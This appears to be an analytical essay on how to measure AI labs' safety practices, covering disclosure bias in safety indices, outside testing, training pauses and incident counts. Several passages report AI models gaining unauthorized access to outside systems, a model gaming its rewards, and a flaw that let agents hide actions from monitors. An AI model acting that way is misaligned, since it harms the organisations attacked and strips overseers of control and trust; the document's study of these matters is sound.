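In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes/no indicators. The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports. If they found no document for an indicator, the company scored zero on it.

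The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, Anthropic got 80 and Apple came last with 13. But only one of the eight commitments, covered by seven of the 30 indicators, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept all eight commitments, published only what that one required, and scored as little as 23 percent.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them. Half of the 16 companies don't make models that produce either, and the researchers gave them full marks.

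The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average is 17 percent in their summary but 23 percent in their results table, only because Palantir, a data analysis company, has zero in the summary and full marks in the table.

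Both figures measure how many of these protections the researchers could find in public, and a lab may have good reasons to keep them secret. For example, describing how it detects disloyal employees would help them avoid detection. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

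Companies disclosed more when asked. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they prevent the theft of their model weights. These included IBM, which had scored zero on the commitment to protect weights at the end of 2024. IBM may have built new protections since then, or it may have described old ones, which would have taken much less work.

The Future of Life Institute's index leaves out how well companies protect their model weights, because they so rarely publish information about it. That avoids penalizing secrecy, but a lab that spends heavily on preventing theft gets no credit for it. If worried leaders spend more on this protection, the index understates the effect of their beliefs.

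### Who answered the survey

Meta did not answer the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition of the index but did for the July 2026 edition, and it rose from sixth to fourth. xAI answered for the December edition but not for the July one, and it fell from fourth to seventh.

| Company | Answered, December 2025 | Answered, July 2026 | December score | July score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
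| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

The six companies that answered both times or neither time lost 0.17 points on average. Relative to that average, Meta, which started answering, gained 0.39 points, and xAI, which stopped, lost 0.35. These differences don't clearly show that answering raises a company's score, because DeepSeek answered neither time and fell even further than xAI. xAI's score could have fallen that much even if it had kept answering.

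The credit the index gives for answering is also too small to explain these changes. With equal weights, going from an F to an A+ on that indicator would add only 0.07 to the overall score. The content of the answers could matter more, because sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies, which many companies don't publish. About three quarters of xAI's fall, measured by its letter grades, came from governance and information sharing, the domains where missing answers would probably lower scores the most.

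But practices may have changed as well. The institute credits Meta with running more tests and publishing a more detailed framework. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A lab without such a team would probably be less careful and would also have fewer people to fill in a 35-question survey about safety.

The institute itself sometimes treats disclosure as improvement. Its December 2025 edition reports that Google DeepMind had "improved governance and accountability mechanisms by sharing details about its whistleblower policy." Sharing the details helps outsiders judge the policy, but it doesn't give an employee who reports a danger any protection the policy didn't already provide.

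### When silence is a bad sign

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a respectable argument in 1981 for assuming the worst about a silent company. The result is called unraveling.

Suppose five labs have true safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each lab knows its own score and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, which is 60. The labs at 80 and 100 therefore gain by revealing theirs. The public then knows the silent labs average only 40, so the lab at 60 reveals its score too. The last two labs average 30, so the lab at 40 does the same. Only the worst lab stays silent, and the public can infer that its score is 20.

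The conclusion assumes that disclosing a score does a lab no harm, though. Suppose that disclosing hurts a lab as much as losing 25 points would, perhaps because it attracts lawsuits. The lab at 100 still discloses its score, and then the lab at 80 does too. The remaining labs average 40. The lab at 60 would gain 20 points by disclosing but lose 25, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. A silent lab could now be anything from terrible to fairly good.

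Disclosure can harm real labs in several ways. Wan and colleagues note that publishing risks may expose a company to liability, and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data. Google told them that details about computing power and model design could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. Anthropic declined to disclose information on 27 of the 100 indicators, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Anthropic also has the highest safety score of the nine labs, so withholding information doesn't always mean a lab is careless about safety.

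Chinese companies have to file information about their algorithms with regulators, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that such rules may partly explain why these companies make fewer voluntary commitments. But the rules can't fully explain why Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek ignored the survey, because Z.ai is subject to the same rules and answered it.

A company's silence is more suspicious when a similar company, with similar legal and security worries, has disclosed the same thing. One company told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell mainly to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Another said its team was too busy to prepare a report, which may be true but isn't very reassuring.

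By this standard, silence about safety test results looks worse than silence about security. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of them, so a rival of similar size can't easily argue that publishing is impossible.

### Worried leaders may simply publish more

Disclosure bias matters most here if leaders' beliefs affect what their labs publish. A leader who fears a catastrophe might publish alarming test results to persuade legislators to act, or to embarrass rivals into running the same tests. An unworried leader may see no reason to publish them. Suppose both their labs follow 70 percent of good practices, but the worried leader's lab discloses 90 percent of those it follows and the other discloses 60 percent. If only disclosed practices count, the labs will score 63 and 42 percent.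 The leaders' different beliefs caused the whole gap, even though the labs are equally careful.

Worry can also make a lab more secretive. A leader who fears terrorists may withhold the results of tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Suppose that worry raises the share of good practices a lab follows from 60 to 80 percent but lowers the share of those practices it discloses from 80 to 60 percent. The score is 48 either way. The worry has made the lab considerably safer, but a researcher using the scorecard would conclude that it had no effect.

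Some disclosure is itself safety conduct. If a leader's fear makes a lab warn the government about a dangerous model, that fear has changed how the lab handles a serious risk. Publishing an organization chart also earns a point in the transparency index, but it protects hardly anyone. A researcher should therefore record the reporting of serious risks separately from testing and safeguards, and should not substitute one for the other.

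The little evidence available suggests that leaders' beliefs aren't the main influence on disclosure. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but in 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Meta's score fell by 23 points and OpenAI's by 13. Zuckerberg and Altman ran these companies in both years, so the changes probably had more to do with business than with new views about extinction risk. Wan and colleagues link such declines in transparency to AI's transition from a research field to a commercial market. However, the leaders' views could also have changed, and most of the index's indicators changed between 2023 and 2025.

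### Ranges instead of scores

A researcher who can't see part of a lab's conduct can still report how much that part might change the lab's score. The researcher finds the lowest possible score by counting every missing answer as bad, and the highest by counting them all as good. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from about 1990.

Suppose three labs receive a survey with 20 yes/no questions about their safety practices.

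| Lab | Questions answered | Good answers | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 12 | 60% | 70% |
| B | 8 | 7 | 35% | 95% |
| C | 20 | 6 | 30% | 30% |

Labs A and B are both safer than Lab C, whatever the missing answers would have been, but it is unclear whether A or B is safer. A conventional scorecard would put A ahead, 60 to 35, because it counts all of B's missing answers as bad.

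The researcher can then work out what someone would have to believe to prefer one lab to the other. Lab A is safer if Lab B follows good practice on fewer than five of the 12 questions it left unanswered, and Lab B is safer if it does so on more than seven. Between five and seven, the result depends on Lab A's two missing answers. People can then argue about how many good practices Lab B is hiding, which is more specific than arguing about secrecy, although it doesn't settle which lab is safer.

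The ranges are often too wide to be useful. In the White House study, a zero can mean that the researchers found no evidence, so the true average could be anywhere from the reported 53 percent to as much as 100 percent. On any question that only the Future of Life Institute's survey can answer, the four companies that didn't respond could each score anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Only ten of the 36 possible pairs among the nine companies consist of two that responded.

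A researcher could compare only those five companies, since all five had the same opportunity to explain themselves. But this would exclude Musk and Mensch, two of the most interesting leaders, and their companies.

### Laws that require disclosure

Disclosure laws may reduce the number of missing answers. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws already in force or due to take effect.

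If every lab has to publish the same facts, differences in openness can no longer distort comparisons of those facts. But SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, and silence on those matters is the hardest to interpret. Companies also write their own frameworks, so two labs can both comply with the law while promising very different things.

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market. Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice or by other means. According to Wan and colleagues, the relevant rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. When they wrote, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

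The EU rules help regulators more than outside researchers because they require little disclosure to the public. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. Mistral signed the whole code and still came last in the safety index. Its practices may be poor, or the EU's regulators may be able to see things that the institute's reviewers couldn't.

One EU rule does require companies to publish a summary of the data used to train each model. Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores in the 2026 edition of their index. Higher scores would reflect better transparency, but they wouldn't mean that companies had begun to handle their data more carefully.

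New disclosure laws also give researchers a chance to measure the bias. Suppose one lab leads another by 20 points before a law forces both to publish their test results, and the lead shrinks to five points immediately afterward. If neither lab had time to change its tests, 15 points of the original gap came from differences in disclosure. In practice, labs rarely have so little time to change. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and they may have changed their practices at the same time.

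### Auditors and evaluators inside the lab

Auditors can check facts that a lab has good reason not to publish. A lab could show its defenses against theft to an auditor, who would announce only that eight of the ten required measures were in place. This would show the public how well the lab protects its models while giving thieves very little information. Audits would be particularly useful for assessing model weight security, where scorers must now either penalize secrecy or ignore the subject.

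The July 2026 safety index suggests audits of this kind were still rare. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, and Anthropic's framework provides for outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. But the index's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. Other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely, though the December edition had credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored.

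An auditor paid by the lab has a reason to be agreeable, though the audit can still be useful, as it is when companies pay the accountants who check their books. The scope of the audit matters just as much, because an auditor who checks only whether a lab followed its framework can give an excellent report to a lab with a weak framework.

Outside testing can also finish too late. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. If the model was dangerous, staff had already been using it. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the lab with continuing access to its models and records, could observe that internal use directly.

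Such evaluators might also see tests that a lab ran but never published, which no scorecard based on public documents can count. They would still depend on the lab for access, and after months in the same office they might adopt its staff's views. Research on leaders' beliefs would also require several labs to admit evaluators on similar terms. If only the labs with worried leaders let them in, disclosure bias would return, because researchers would know those labs in detail and have to guess about the rest.

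## Measuring conduct that labs do not choose how to report

Embedded evaluators could eventually see what public documents leave out. Until then, a researcher can look for facts that a lab can't easily word in its own favor, such as a release date or the result of an outside test. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording in safety frameworks often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A release date is easier to check than such a commitment. Labs still have some influence over every measure below, because they decide who can test their models early and, often, whether to announce that they have held something back.

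### The wait for a safety report

The simplest measure is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its safety test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days later, and a fuller version on 28 April. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. Anthropic and OpenAI both published test results at release that year, according to the transparency index.

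The length of the delay depends on which start and end dates are used. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and made the model generally available only in June, so counting from general availability gives no delay. A sensible rule is to count from the first day the public could use the model, whatever the company called it, to the day the company publishes results for the dangers named in its own framework.

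A report published on time can also describe the wrong model. In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google referred readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests. Google DeepMind also told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to the model between testing and release, which the card did not mention.

xAI's delay seems to have disappeared quickly. Its card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day the model came out. Musk ran the company throughout, so a change in leader is not the explanation. Criticism of the Grok 4 release may have had an effect, and so may the approach of California's SB 53, which requires the report no later than the model's release. If companies obey, the delay will be zero for all of them, and the measure will stop telling us anything about their leaders. The 2025 figures are more useful for that purpose because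 the companies had more choice.

### Time and access for outside testers

Outside testers need enough time with a model and a version that does not refuse their requests. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, the tester does not learn whether it is able to. Some labs therefore provide a "helpful-only" version, without the training and filters that make the public version refuse.

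The Future of Life Institute combined the companies' answers to its survey with what they had published about their latest models.

| Company | Outside testers named | Highest level of access | Longest continuous access | Testing finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Unreleased version, with its full reasoning | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | At least 7 | Helpful-only version | 2 to 3 weeks | No |
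| Google DeepMind | 3 | Safety filters switched off | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Meta | 8 | Helpful-only version | Not stated | Yes |
| Z.ai | None | None | None | Does not apply |

The institute found no details of outside testing before release at xAI, and no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The number of testers is a poor guide to how thoroughly a model was tested. By that count, Meta ranks first and Anthropic ranks behind Google DeepMind. But Anthropic's single tester, the UK AI Security Institute, examined both the model's hacking ability and its tendency to misbehave. Meta's eight include Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake in 2025, and several firms that helped Meta design tests and interpret the results.

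According to the last column, Meta finished its outside tests before most of its staff could use the model and OpenAI did not, although Zuckerberg sounds less worried than Altman. But this is only one answer from each company about one model, which doesn't prove how either company usually behaves.

Even when outsiders run the tests, the lab may control what they publish. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and written answers to its questions. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test. A researcher should record who could veto publication, as well as how long the test lasted.

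Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders much deeper access, which gives researchers another pair of dates to compare. On 12 September 2026, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team such access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, although customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may object to a redaction in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

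OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about a month after Anthropic's announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. So Anthropic delivered sooner and apparently more fully. It may not have been eager about every term, though, since Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

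### The same test for every lab

Labs choose different tests for their own reports, so their results are hard to compare. Government institutes can run the same test on several companies' models. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Its testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 percent.

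Differences in disclosure are unlikely to explain a gap that large, because the testers did not rely on DeepSeek's own account. But the gap is weak evidence about Liang's beliefs, because DeepSeek also had less money than its American rivals and less experience with customers who attack its models, which could also explain it. A US government body has some interest in finding fault with Chinese AI, so it would help if another country's institute repeated the tests.

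Comparisons among the leading labs are harder to find. The UK institute tested the hacking abilities of both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI also gave the institute prototype safeguards and internal design information as part of a longer collaboration. Two tests by the same institute are comparable only if it had similar access for both. Some results are also unavailable because, according to what OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, the British and American institutes sometimes prefer to keep their findings private.

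Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark covers more companies. It scores models from 0 to 1 on how they handle violent, fraudulent, discriminatory and other harmful requests. In the results that the institute retrieved on 31 May 2026, Alibaba Cloud scored highest (0.98), followed by OpenAI (0.97), Anthropic (0.96), Google DeepMind and xAI (both 0.87), Z.ai (0.81), DeepSeek (0.80) and Mistral (0.67). Meta had no score.

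Alibaba Cloud ranked first although its leaders rarely discuss extreme risk in public, which counts against the idea that a safe model requires a worried leader. But refusing everyday harmful requests is different from preventing a catastrophe, and any company that sells a chatbot has commercial and legal reasons to refuse them.

The scores need checking too. Google's model got 0.00 on the part of the benchmark that tests for social bias, where guessing among the three answers would get about a third right. The benchmark accepts only exact matches there, so the model probably gave its answers in the wrong format. Google's published average of 0.87 covers only its other four scores. Including the zero would lower it to 0.70, barely above Mistral's.

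### Staff and computing power

Researchers might expect a leader who fears a catastrophe to spend more on preventing one. Ideally, they would compare the shares of each lab's technical staff and computing power that go to safety, rather than the totals, because a big company can employ more safety researchers than a small one while caring less about safety.

Hardly any of the figures are public. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Those people work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, and we can't calculate their share of Z.ai's technical staff without knowing the total. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams but did not say how many people worked on them.

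Temporary transfers are easier to find, but their dates matter. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If that is right, the transfer came before the July disclosures and counts as planned spending on security, although it looks like a response to the summer's incidents in the Axios article, which is about that response. The transfer was also partly ordinary self-defense, since Anthropic had concluded that its new model was worth stealing.

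OpenAI has published one figure for computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's estimate that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing as running the models being monitored. The percentage is relative to the monitored work, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's total computing that goes to safety. If the monitored work made up a tenth of the total, monitoring would take 2 percent of it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety that summer, but a shift can't be compared with another company's until both disclose their totals.

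OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute about its foundation's $25 billion commitment to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. That may do a lot of good, but counting it as spending on the safety of OpenAI's own models would be a mistake.

### Training pauses as costly restraint

A company that stops training a model loses time to its competitors, so a pause is better evidence of caution than a speech. But even an unworried chief executive might pause after a public break-in. A pause is stronger evidence if the company's own tests found a danger that nobody outside knew about, because the company was then freer to continue.

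The 2026 pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing well. The tasks take place in software environments, and a badly built one can teach the model to cheat.

| What the company held back | Length | Trigger | Published cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training of Mythos Preview, February | Three days of training undone | The model was gaming its rewards | The three days | Before outside exposure |
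| Anthropic: changes to RL environments, April | About a month | Faulty environments were outpacing its reviewers | None | Before outside exposure |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models for release, summer | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | "Great cost and delays", no amount | After Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
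| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release, August | Several weeks | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Delay, no amount | Before any known harm from Astra |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL, summer | Several weeks for the RL | Claude's unauthorized access to outside systems | None | After OpenAI's disclosure; start date not given |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | Ended 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | "Real competitive cost", no amount | Unclear |

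OpenAI's two-week pause is the weakest evidence of a leader's own caution, because it came after another company had been attacked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the research prototype involved, which it had never meant to release, but the pause went further and covered other models as well.

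The Astra delay is more telling because nobody had been hurt and OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a White House official's statement that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release, and says this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the attack, and its written framework called for stronger safeguards if a model reached the level that Astra seemed to be approaching, so the delay could reflect Altman's beliefs, the framework or the bad publicity. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to release the model soon.

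Anthropic's February and April episodes came earlier still, when no outsider was complaining. In February, the same month it weakened its pledge to pause, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. It went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the environments. In April it froze changes to its environments for roughly a month, flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

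These look like good decisions, but a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, so a leader who cared only about sales might have made them too. A freeze on changes to environments is a milder step than a halt to training. The public learned of both episodes from a post Anthropic wrote after its models had broken into other people's systems. It had good reason then to mention earlier precautions. Other labs may have undone days of training without telling anyone.

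The summer pauses show that the date of a comparison can change its result. When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, Anthropic said that its safety guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Anyone who compared the two companies on 20 August would have recorded restraint at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

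Anthropic's pause was probably narrower, since it covered the riskier environments rather than all RL on its newest models. By the end of August most of its RL had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review. Axios quoted the company's explanation that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where it tests models. Its motives are still as hard to separate as OpenAI's.

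Nobody has published a good estimate of what any of the pauses cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, gives an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million in computing, but that is for investigating the hack, not the pause. OpenAI's machines may not have sat idle during the two weeks without RL on its newest models, because the company could have used them for other work. To compare the pauses, a researcher would need to know how much computing each company left unused or moved to less valuable work, and for how long.

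It is also odd to reward a company for stopping to repair defenses it should already have had. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. A lab that had built several layers at the start might have had no reason to pause. Readers therefore need to consider the restraint column together with the record of what went wrong.

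### Why incident counts mislead

Counting break-ins does not show which lab is safest. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August, Axios referred to recent cyber incidents reported by every major AI lab, which would include Google and Meta.

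The two figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI is dozens of times worse than Anthropic. OpenAI's figure counts organizations that received a notice after a broad review of past activity, while Anthropic's counts incidents in one set of evaluations. Some of OpenAI's notices may also concern minor matters.

More capable models also have more opportunities to cause incidents. A weak model may never escape a badly sealed test environment, which leaves its developer with a clean record despite poor containment. Mistral or Alibaba Cloud could have few incidents for that reason, in which case their leaders would deserve no credit for it.

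Testing also raises the count. Labs run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, and Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence and working around obstacles, the same habits that lead a model to go beyond what it is permitted to do. In the UK institute's case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and removed its cyber safeguards. An institute that tests one company's models more often than another's will record a higher count for the first company.

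How closely a lab examines its results also affects what it reports, because it can't report an intrusion that its monitors missed. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents after OpenAI had disclosed its own. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from others, after the fact. It has also said that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

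Incident databases can add another distortion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) is the monitor's entry for the Astra slowdown. The entry is justified because the news revealed a dangerous capability, but a researcher who simply counted entries would count OpenAI's caution against it.

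The remedy is to divide by the number of opportunities, and then to ask how many intrusions went unseen or unreported. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Actual intrusions | 20 | 10 |
| Share detected | 90% | 40% |
| Share of detected intrusions disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Reported intrusions | 18 | 2 |
| Reported intrusions per 10,000 runs | 0.9 | 1.0 |
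| Actual intrusions per 10,000 runs | 1 | 5 |

Lab B's models break out five times as often as Lab A's, but Lab A reports nine times as many intrusions. Dividing each lab's count by its number of runs makes the labs look about equal. This corrects for the amount of testing, but not for Lab B missing most of its intrusions and leaving half of the rest unreported.

Zero incidents can mean very little when there were few runs. If a lab finds no intrusions in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 runs, it could be as high as about 3 in 100.

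Giving every lab's models the same test would avoid most of these difficulties. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives models hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI made both models as well as the test. If an outside institute ran a similar test on every lab's models, with the same tools and number of attempts, the results would not depend on how carefully each company watched itself or how much it chose to admit. They would show how the models tend to behave, but measuring how well a lab contains them would require a separate test.

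### A scoring sheet

The sheet below has six measures. To fill it in fairly, a researcher should use the same cut-off date for all nine companies, assess each company's most capable public model, and record the source of every entry. The safety reports are from 2025, when companies had more freedom over timing, and the other entries are from 2026. "Empty" means the evidence above gives no value, so an empty restraint cell does not show that a company never held anything back.

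| Company | Days from release to safety report | Longest outside access before release | Score on a common test (HELM Safety) | Share of staff or computing for safety | Restraint before outside exposure | Intrusions per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | Empty | 0.96 | Empty | February and April | Empty |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 to 3 weeks | 0.97 | Empty | Astra delay | Empty |
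| Google DeepMind | 22 | 2 to 3 weeks | 0.87 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Meta | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Z.ai | Empty | None | 0.81 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Alibaba Cloud | Empty | Empty | 0.98 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| xAI | 42 | Empty | 0.87 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| DeepSeek | Empty | Empty | 0.80 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Mistral | Empty | Empty | 0.67 | Empty | Empty | Empty |

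Of the 54 cells, 37 are empty, including every cell for safety resources and intrusion rates. The fullest column is HELM Safety, which has the least to do with catastrophic risk, so adding the columns into a total would mostly reward companies for refusing everyday bad requests. A better method is to compare two labs on one measure at a time, and only where both have an entry. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see the number of test runs and the size of the safety teams. A researcher could ask all nine companies to let an outsider publish those two figures.

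## Measuring leaders' beliefs and testing which came first

After measuring what labs do, researchers still have to measure what the labs' leaders believe, which no outside institute can test. The evidence is what leaders have said and written, mostly in public and often while raising money, hiring or lobbying. It can mislead because leaders may not believe what they say, or may believe it because of their jobs.

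### Whose belief to measure

It is better to measure the beliefs of whoever could stop a launch and make that decision stick than to pick the chief executive, the usual choice. At Meta, Zuckerberg fits both descriptions because he controls a majority of the company's votes. The choice is harder at OpenAI. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The directors could not make their decision stick, so they would have been a poor choice under this rule.

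The choice of which leader represents a company can change the result. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024, which is blunter than anything Zuckerberg said that year. The gap in belief between Meta and Anthropic looks wider if LeCun represents Meta than if Zuckerberg does. Founders who have stepped back can matter too. Larry Page no longer runs Google, but he and Sergey Brin still control most of the shareholder votes.

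The researcher should choose which leader to study before reading any quotations, to avoid picking whoever fits the theory. The analysis is then worth repeating with the runner-up, such as Pichai in place of Hassabis. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because it would produce a moderate level of worry that neither of them holds.

### Ranking the evidence

Some statements are harder to fake than others. The ranking below is a reasonable default.

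| Evidence, hardest to fake first | What helps or hurts its credibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages released in court | The writer didn't expect the public to read them | Altman's emails to Musk in 2015 |
| Statements from before the leader held the post | The speaker had no lab to promote | Musk's 2014 warning about AI |
| Statements against the company's interest | The speaker may pay for making them | Zuckerberg's 2024 remark that worrying about bioweapons makes sense, while Meta gave its models away |
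| Signed declarations | They are public and dated, but signing is cheap and someone else chose the words | The 2023 statement on extinction |
| Interviews | The speaker can prepare, but follow-up questions help | Hassabis on deceptive AI in 2025 |
| Company posts | Lawyers and publicists may have written them | OpenAI's November 2025 post on superintelligence |

It is often hard to tell whether a statement goes against a company's interest. In 2023, Altman urged senators to require federal licenses for AI. That looks like it went against OpenAI's interest, unless licensing would have hurt smaller rivals more, as Mensch implied when he complained about large companies. A researcher should therefore write down why a statement went against the company's interest and let somebody else challenge the reason.

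People also write private messages, such as emails, to persuade the recipient, who may be a donor. A diary is better evidence because diarists have no other reader to persuade, though they may still deceive themselves.

### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

The best private record of any lab's founders comes from a lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk complained that the court never ruled on the merits (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The documents are still useful, but the verdict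 doesn't settle whose account of the founders' motives is right.

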